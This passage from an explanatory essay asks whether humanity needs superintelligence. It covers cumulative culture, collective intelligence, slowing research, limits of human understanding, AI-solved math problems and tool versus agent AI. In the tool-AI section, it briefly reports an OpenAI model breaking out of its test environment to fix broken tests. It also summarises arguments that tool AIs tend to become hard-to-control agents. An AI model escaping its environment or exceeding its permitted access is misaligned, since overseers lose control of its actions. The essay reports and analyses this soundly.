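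Nintil is more optimistic still, arguing that Alexander's examples mix several different problems, including ignorance, irrationality and bad incentives, which look more frightening together than apart. People also aren't perfectly selfish, many real dilemmas repeat, and societies have norms and contracts for dealing with them. The distinction between the problems matters because a cleverer mind would help directly with ignorance and irrationality, but would help with bad incentives only if it could find a way to change them.

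Nintil concludes that people can handle today's coordination traps, and that the hard cases are possible future ones, including a badly designed superintelligence. That seems too optimistic about war and climate change. But its preferred alternative, many overlapping institutions and a little altruism, doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligent ruler and give it the right values. If several companies or countries built superintelligences at about the same time, those systems would face a prisoner's dilemma too, unless one of them won outright, they could prove their intentions to each other, or somebody gave them rules that rewarded cooperation.

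## How shared knowledge and communication extend what people can do

Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) uses this example to show how baffling the methods of a much greater mind might be. But human brains have hardly changed since then. People can build air conditioners now because they inherited several centuries of physics and engineering.

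Yudkowsky's example therefore also supports an objection to the track-record argument. "Human-level intelligence" describes a single brain, and Antikythera notes that the usual history of AI compares machines with a single human. Humanity's abilities also depend on accumulated knowledge, tools and communication, which keep growing while brains stay the same. If the objection is right, it casts doubt on premise 4, which says that knowledge, institutions and tools can't raise the limit on what people achieve.

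### How skills build up over generations

The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools and four kinds of wood. Small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could spoil the arrow. One person starting from nothing would probably never have worked out the whole procedure. This skill is an example of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

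Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes the arrows and offers a mathematical model of how such skills grow or disappear. In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, through luck, mistakes and experiments, and β measures how widely. A few learners may end up better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

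−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the probability distribution Henrich chose for the copying errors.

The −α term is what people lose through poor copying. The rest is what they gain by choosing the best of many copies, and it grows with the size of the group. Skill improves only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires N, the number of learners, to be greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 600 learners. Harder skills have a higher ratio of α to β, so they need many more people to sustain them.

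| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians made about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had most of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from the past 3,500 years. Henrich estimates that the island's 4,000 or so people included about 800 potential learners of any given skill. According to the table, that is enough to keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 8. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanians lost some difficult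 techniques while their stone tools improved a little, without assuming that anybody became less intelligent.

Greater intelligence could also help in this model. If cleverer learners made smaller copying errors, so that α/β fell from 8 to 7, a group could keep the skill with 63% fewer people. But if their copies were also more alike, β would fall too, and progress might slow down. Each additional person helps less as a group grows, because the gain depends on the logarithm of N. Going from one billion learners to eight billion adds only about 2.1β to the improvement in each generation, the same as going from 100 to 800.

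### Whether larger groups really do better

Islands are a good place to test the idea because it is fairly clear who belongs to each population. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact, counting both the tools and their working parts. In an example given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The pattern was far from perfect, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22.

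Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that both the model and the evidence are weak. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making things that were harder to make, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. They also found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two of them, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population size.

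Vaesen and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best expert available. Henrich had already shown that if people copy the best expert only some of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. However, Vaesen and colleagues found no effect of population size in simulations where people learned only from a parent. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people in such societies learn from experts other than their parents, and Vaesen and colleagues report that this varies a lot between societies.

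The effect may be more common among people who grow their own food than among hunter-gatherers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that, among 40 such groups, population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts. But larger societies also have more specialists, who can spend years on one craft, and this could explain the pattern without Henrich's mechanism.

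Laboratory experiments haven't settled whether larger groups do better, either. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students play a computer game, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Groups of two to sixteen players learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and the larger groups were better at keeping and improving the designs. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found that larger groups did better in an experiment where 80 people solved jigsaw puzzles.

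In another experiment, people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four earlier participants. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that the planes flew further over time only when people saw one earlier participant's work. People who saw the work of two or four had better designs available but may have had too much to remember. This suggests that a larger store of knowledge can be useless, or even harmful, if people can't find and absorb the good parts.

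The evidence that population size by itself drives technology is mixed, but the objection to the track-record argument doesn't depend on that claim. The other factors Vaesen and colleagues suggest, such as specialisation and environmental risk, would also lead people to achieve more without better brains. Both sides accept that people inherit far more knowledge than any one of them could develop alone.

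### Groups that are good at thinking together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested whether the same is true of groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five, which worked on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that were good at one task tended to be good at others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor was only weakly correlated with the average intelligence of a group's members (about 0.15) and the intelligence of its smartest member (about 0.19). Scores were higher in groups where people were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and where no one dominated the conversation.

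If that is right, better organised meetings could make a group more capable without making any member cleverer. But in three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that members' individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that a general factor exists.

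The largest study so far supports Woolley's view. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined data from 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found a general factor and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check. The experiments also involved small groups working for at most a few hours, so they are weak evidence of how well people in a government or a scientific field could think together.

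Much larger groups have a different problem. Their members need to know what others know, which Weyl calls common knowledge. Harvard reports that he uses the example of "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which everyone can see that the emperor is naked but nobody acts on it until a child laughs in public. The Columbia Data Science Institute's account of his December 2025 lecture adds the example of China's "50 Cent Army", which floods social media with distractions to stop people from forming a shared understanding. Weyl also says that people in Western countries misjudge how tolerant their political opponents are of violence. A society could therefore become less able to act together even while its members stay intelligent and well informed.

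### Knowledge that no single mind holds

Markets let strangers use one another's knowledge without talking to each other. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined that a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, and their users economise too. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarce, but they respond much as they would if they knew.

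Hayek was arguing against central planning. He thought the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each have a little of it, such as a shipper who knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. A planner's main difficulty is getting these facts, and a superintelligent planner would face it too. It could collect and process far more data than any ministry could in 1945, but people would still have reasons to mislead it, just as buyers and sellers have reasons to mislead each other when they bargain.

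Prices are also a poor guide to some of the things people care about most. The fish farmers on Alexander's lake pollute it because nobody charges them for the damage. A tuberculosis patient who can't afford a test has little effect on how many tests companies make, however much she needs one. Markets show that ordinary people can coordinate on an enormous scale, but mostly to produce what people can pay for.

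### Whether civilisation is already a superintelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. He sees individual minds as only parts of this larger system. He says that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence, and adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its outstanding problems. He concludes that civilisation as a whole might eventually produce superhuman AI, but that no single AI could then rapidly improve itself, any more than a single person can.

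The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay. He says self-improvement does happen, but at the level of civilisation, as people use existing tools to invent better ones. He rejects Good's idea that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, and doesn't expect one mind to replace the many people whose work leads to new inventions. The writer de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agrees that self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, but thinks another of Chiang's assumptions makes the essay's argument fail.

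Magnus Vinding, who writes about how to reduce suffering, thinks such debates confuse cognitive ability with the general ability to achieve goals, because people call both "intelligence" (*Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*). If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, he says, their cars would be no faster and they would have no more energy. They might improve their machines more quickly, but many machines already run at 15% to 40% of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a similar distinction between intelligence and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

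The distinction is useful because defining superintelligence as "the ability to achieve goals" makes it true by definition that superintelligence would help. But Vinding's example mostly describes the immediate effects of higher intelligence. Over time, people with an IQ of 200 might find cheaper ways to make solar panels or run an economy, even if they could hardly improve a turbine. He also notes that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or declined slightly. That could mean that thinking isn't what limits growth, or that human thinking does limit it and earlier computers couldn't replace enough of it.

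According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, Weyl tells his audience that "we are the superintelligence", meaning our civilisation, and that the real task is to get better at it. He wants AI to help people think together, and he cites systems such as Community Notes, which attaches a note to a social media post only when people with different views find the note helpful. This is a serious alternative to building a machine that replaces human judgement, but these promising examples don't show that such tools would be enough to prevent a war.

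A powerful civilisation may also pursue the wrong things. In an earlier article, Chiang compared capitalism to the superintelligent AI people fear, since both pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore everything else. Alexander disliked the article but accepted the comparison in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), adding that politics similarly selects for whatever wins elections. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang has since said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it. So even if civilisation is as capable as Chollet and Weyl think, it may still farm billions of animals in misery or fill the air with carbon dioxide, and better tools and more knowledge would help it do so.

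### Many ordinary minds and one deeper mind

Yudkowsky's most important reply is that many ordinary minds don't add up to one much better mind. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but no number of them could send one to the Moon. He thinks the lives of high-IQ people are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because all human brains have basically the same design and differ only slightly. As for children who grow up without culture, he says that human brains didn't need to evolve with everything built in, because nearly all children grow up around other people. A designer might still be able to build in more.

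Yudkowsky also argues that groups waste much of their members' ability. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won an internet game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves on a forum and voted on them with advice from four strong young players. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which makes it hard to combine thousands of brains into anything like one large brain.

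The game is only partly evidence against groups, though. It lasted four months, and the world team played far better than most of its members could have alone. Kasparov could also have read the team's forum, while the team had no access to his thinking. Chess also suits a single expert because one person can consider the whole position, whereas nobody could run a hospital or build an airliner alone. Still, groups clearly lose information and time when they communicate, and adding people often increases the loss.

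The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between Chollet and Yudkowsky. In a blog post about Chollet's essay, he agrees that people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone, and he mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he disagrees with Chollet's claim that science progresses at a steady rate. He thinks it has accelerated because each advance supplies tools for the next, as when physics leads to better computers, which then help physicists. (Whether research is now slowing down is a separate dispute.) He also says that simulating even average people, in large enough numbers and at high enough speed, would accelerate discovery, though he expects progress to come from better tools instead.

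If much of human intelligence lies in books and software, as Chollet says, an AI system can learn from them too. DeepMind's first champion Go program learned from a database of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI might overtake human knowledge in other fields.

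Vinding objects that those three days depended on decades of work by many people on the hardware and the algorithm. That is true, but the finished program still outplays everyone who helped to make it. A better objection is that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise it millions of times on a computer, which isn't possible for medicine or diplomacy.

Computers have one large advantage over people in sharing what they learn. As Yudkowsky says, every new human has to start from nothing, while a program can copy what another program knows. In Henrich's model, perfect copying would make α zero, and even a tiny population would never lose a skill. But it would also make β zero, so skills wouldn't improve. Thousands of identical copies of an AI system might preserve knowledge perfectly but all make the same mistakes, unless they experimented in different ways.

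The growth of human knowledge therefore shows that humanity isn't bound by the limits of one brain, but it doesn't show that people will learn to govern themselves before a new weapon kills them. AI could speed up that growth even if no single system were much cleverer than a person. Barak's simulated population of average people might solve problems that have defeated everyone so far by working on them for the equivalent of many centuries. But a large and fast enough population of such minds might count as superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, and people could find it as hard to control as a single superhuman mind.

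## Whether human inquiry is slowing or has fixed limits

Shared knowledge raises what people can achieve only while they keep adding to it. Someone defending premise 4 of the track-record argument could therefore claim that human research has diminishing returns, with each advance taking more work than the last, or, more boldly, that some problems are beyond human minds altogether. Either claim could be true without the other, since research could keep slowing forever without reaching anything people can't understand, or advance quickly until it does.

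### More researchers for the same progress

Economists often split the growth of ideas into two parts:

growth of ideas = research productivity × number of researchers.

Suppose 1,000 researchers each add 0.002 percentage points to a country's yearly growth, for a total of 2%. If their productivity halves, the same people produce growth of only 1%, and the country needs 2,000 researchers to get back to 2%. After five halvings it needs 32,000.

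Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in various industries, products and firms and found it everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity on chips has halved roughly every ten years. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. A follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, mentioned on the blog Nintil, found similar declines in China and Germany.

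Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, questions the choice to treat steady percentage growth as normal, on which the result depends. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, meant adding about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with 2.3 billion means adding a million times as many with only 18 times the researchers. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more. Neither measure quite fits the track-record argument, which is about whether research is getting closer to things people want, such as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

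### Why discoveries may take more work

Benjamin Jones (2009), not the Jones who worked with Bloom, blames a "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising more narrowly and working in bigger teams. Jones found signs of all three responses among American inventors, whose teams grew by about 17% a decade. In a later study, he found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors were about eight years older when they began producing major ideas at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning.

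This explanation helps the track-record argument because it relies on limits of human biology, namely that lifetimes are short and everyone starts from nothing. But the burden can also shrink, because a good theory can replace a mass of separate facts. Students now learn in a year what took the inventors of calculus decades to work out.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. A later paper counts +1 if it cites the new work but none of the new work's own references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average. If five later papers cite only the new work, three cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2. A high score suggests that the work made earlier research less relevant. The average score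 for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that much of this decline came from faulty data. If a database has no record of a paper's references, it can't count later papers as citing them, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common for older papers, which makes older research look more disruptive than it was. Park's team answered that a clear decline remains even with the critics' own method. The decline is probably real but smaller than first reported. The original study also found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant, so the average may have fallen mainly because people publish many more ordinary ones.

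### If the number of researchers falls

For two centuries, growing populations and longer schooling increased the number of researchers. That may not last, because more than half of countries now have birth rates too low to maintain their populations in the long run. *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by Bloom's co-author Charles Jones, examines what would follow if populations shrank.

In a simple version of his model, growth starts at 2% a year and research productivity halves each time the stock of ideas grows by 26%, which roughly matches the American figures. The table gives the stock of ideas as a multiple of today's.

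| Years from now | Researchers increase 1% a year | Number stays constant | Researchers decrease 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 9.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Eventual limit | none | none | 1.9 |

With a constant number of researchers, progress slows but never stops. If their number shrinks at a rate η, the stock of ideas can never grow by more than a factor of

(1 + βg/η)^(1/β),

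where g is the starting growth rate and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here β is 3, so the limit is (1 + 3 × 2%/1%)^(1/3) = 7^(1/3), or about 1.9. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

A steady, permanent population decline is an extreme assumption. Only a small share of people do research, so the number of researchers could grow for a long time even in a shrinking population, especially if more people in poor countries had the chance to become researchers. Machines could also do the work. Only the number of researchers matters in this model, so a million AI systems with the ability of an ordinary researcher would help as much as a million people. If research is slowing for lack of researchers, it needs more minds, but not necessarily superhuman ones. The model leaves out any problem that no number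 of ordinary researchers could solve.

### Universal explainers and closed minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that any mind can understand, so the only problems beyond them are those that no mind could solve. Part of his case rests on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a simple machine that, given enough time and memory, could carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind could. Deutsch thinks brains are universal in the same way. If so, a more advanced mind could outdo people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers. He also thinks that declaring part of nature inexplicable is no better than believing in the supernatural.

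The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand the theory. Monkeys are closed to the theory of electrons, for example. McGinn thinks people are similarly closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. People learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by observation. Each method shows only one of the two, and he thinks neither can reveal what connects them. He still thinks an ordinary natural explanation exists, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy.

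Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how brains produce consciousness and can reject bad answers. That is some reason for hope, though a question can be easier to understand than its answer. Physicists in 1800 could ask what made the Sun hot, but they had no concept of nuclear fusion. They might reasonably have thought the answer would always be beyond them, yet it was found little more than a century later. People who are stuck on a question can't easily tell whether they are incapable of understanding the answer or just haven't found it yet.

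Deutsch's argument also has a gap. With enough paper, a person could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and still not see why its moves were good. So being able to carry out any computation doesn't obviously mean being able to understand every explanation. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, so a brain could carry it out too, but doing so might take a human brain a thousand years.

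Even if McGinn is right that humans can't explain consciousness, much of a good future, such as curing tuberculosis, wouldn't require a theory of it. A near-best future might, because people would have to know which animals and machines can suffer.

### What a person could compute and what a person could finish

Some calculations are possible for a person in principle but would take longer than a lifetime. One example is working out the permanent of a large enough square grid of numbers directly, which means taking every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplying the chosen numbers together, and adding up the results. A 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion of these products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes. A person who finished one every second without sleeping would need about 197 years.

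The determinant is the same sum except that half the products are subtracted instead of added. It has as many terms, but a method called Gaussian elimination cuts the work for a 13-by-13 grid to about 700 multiplications and divisions, which a patient person could finish in a few days. So a task that looks far too long for a human life may only need a better method.

Sometimes there is no such method to find. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, found by one of its Claude models, that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. A computer has checked Anthropic's proof, but NDTV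 quotes the company's documentation as saying that no human mathematician has. If the proof is right, the limit also applies to a superintelligence, which could do each step faster but couldn't find a shortcut.

People can also be wrong about where such limits lie. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no method can solve certain problems much faster than a very slow search. In October OpenAI announced a disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and experts have begun working out what it means.

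Memory may be a harder limit than time. People can keep only a few unrelated things in mind at once, so they understand a long argument by breaking it into parts and remembering a summary of each. That works for most of science, but an explanation with a thousand parts that all depended on one another might be true, and even written down, without anyone being able to understand it.

### The least intelligence that will do

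Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans may be about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence gradually. They split from the ancestors of chimpanzees more than six million years ago, but farming, writing and industry all appeared in roughly the last 12,000 years. If civilisation began almost as soon as our ancestors were clever enough to start it, humans are probably not much cleverer than the minimum required.

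People with brains about as large as ours lived for a few hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. This suggests that people were clever enough to farm long before they did, but lacked either a warm, steady climate or enough accumulated knowledge.

If Bostrom is right anyway, intelligence can probably go far beyond the human level. His claim also makes premise 3 more believable, since it would be a coincidence if a species with barely enough intelligence to start a civilisation had enough for every problem that civilisation later faced. But the intelligence needed to start a civilisation may also be enough to continue it, just as a match only just hot enough to light a bonfire doesn't limit how hot the bonfire gets.

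Bostrom's suggestion is compatible with Deutsch's. The Manchester Baby, a computer that first ran in 1948, had a memory of only 32 words, but with enough extra memory and time it could have run any program that a modern laptop can. People could likewise be universal explainers and still be very limited compared with other possible minds. In practice, it would then matter whether they could find the answers before an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war ended the search.

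### Problems that AI has solved

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, but they solved few of the problems in the most careful test. For that test, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting that were still open in August 2026. Five AI models each got one attempt per problem, with 72 hours and $300 to spend. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

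Progress since then has been fast. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it probably failed on most of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

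The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half, and the reader would probably understand very little of it.

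The proof is very likely correct. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. Rubinstein found no errors when he checked it separately, including with a second proof checker that shares no code with the first (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). His attempt at a readable guide runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen steps it doesn't prove. In early December there was still no complete account that people could read, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

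A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the statement in the file. People still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out. That is fairly easy for the Riemann Hypothesis, which takes a few lines to state, but it can be harder for other problems. Hindustan Times reports that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to a problem about fluid flow doesn't match the accompanying paper, though the code probably contains a valid solution.

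### Whether people could have solved them

When AI solves a problem that people hadn't solved, that doesn't show that people couldn't have solved it. One of OpenAI's October results solved half of another famous problem by proving that the equations physicists use for the forces inside atoms are mathematically sound. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s." If he is right, the problem needed more people of Balaban's ability who were willing to work on it, and the equation for idea growth describes that shortage well.

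The Riemann proof is a less clear case. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument about a simpler version of the problem and found a substitute for the step that didn't carry over, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. On the day he announced the proof, another mathematician released a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours. If Masullo can repair it, people could clearly have proved the hypothesis without AI, but his failure would prove little, because others might have succeeded in another fifty years.

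Some observers think AI is already finding ideas that people never would. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, told Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that the tools Claude used on the permanent would never have occurred to a human mathematician. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test whether people would eventually have thought of them. But these systems have done in months what people hadn't done in decades, so a goal with a deadline may need their help even if people could reach it in principle.

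They have also done it without being superintelligent, which weakens premise 4. If a mathematician using a powerful but uneven AI system can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, then better tools can raise the limit on what people achieve.

People now know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why, and for many practical purposes that may be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But people who don't understand a result may also miss its uses. In November OpenAI published an AI-written paper on multiplying grids of numbers, whose summary mentioned in passing a result of a kind that computer scientists had sought since the 1970s. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), outside researchers were the ones who noticed it.

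AI also gets stuck on some of the same problems as people. Each elliptic curve, a type of equation used in encryption, has a number called its rank, and mathematicians don't know whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how people using AI have searched about ten billion billion curves since the summer and raised the record from 29 to 32. All the new curves came from a method that Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies invented in 2006. Blair Butler, who helped find one of them, thinks settling the question would take a new idea, which no one seems to have found yet, with or without AI.

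## Better tools, better institutions and enhanced people

The track-record argument tends to omit the options between present arrangements and superintelligence, though mathematicians who work with AI are already using one of them. These options include AI that stays a tool, better ways of making decisions together, and people who are somewhat cleverer or kinder than people today. If any of these could bring about a good future, premise 4 is false. But some would take decades, and others might turn out to be superhuman intelligence in another form.

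### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do) and intelligence (how well they do mental tasks). A bot that bids in auctions mainly has autonomy, while AlphaGo mainly had intelligence, which it could apply only to Go. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems with one of these properties, and can manage systems with two if they take much more care. He would stop companies from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, because such systems could replace people entirely and might be impossible to control.

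AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is narrow in this sense and very good at its task. By Aguirre's figures, it took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. By 2022 it had predicted more than 200 million structures, while experimenters had worked out roughly 200,000 in half a century. Medicine hasn't become a thousand times faster, because knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. Aguirre thinks that giving existing researchers more tools like this would achieve most of what people hope to get from superintelligence. He accepts that some cures would come later and considers this a real drawback.

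Critics doubt that AI tools would remain tools rather than become agents. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that a system that only gives advice will be less intelligent and less efficient than one that acts and learns from the results, so it will be worth less money. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on LessWrong, argues that when someone asks a tool how best to reach a goal with the resources they have, the best plan may be to put the tool in charge, because it is one of those resources and perhaps the most powerful.

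Engineers who want to keep a system docile may also be unable to do so. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Aguirre concedes part of this. He says that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

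These are good reasons to expect tools to become agents if nobody intervenes, but they are weaker objections to a rule that binds everyone. A company that builds only tools may lose customers to one that builds agents, but a rule for the whole industry would remove that disadvantage. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits on computing power because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He expects the limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, so they might hold for years but probably not for centuries.

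Aguirre also suggests combining many limited components into a larger system that people can monitor and understand. No component would come close to matching a person in all three respects, but the whole system would be highly general and capable. If it were capable enough, it would count as superintelligence, because the usual definition doesn't require autonomy. If such a system succeeded, it would show that people don't need an autonomous AI, but not that human-level intelligence is enough.

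### AI that helps people agree

Reaching agreement is slow partly because somebody has to find out what everyone thinks and then write something they can all accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how Americans changed the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patients' groups praised the new rules, but the consultation took 20 years.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that drafts such statements in seconds, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in groups of about five each wrote a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed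 the group the drafts that did best. Members ranked these drafts and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions.

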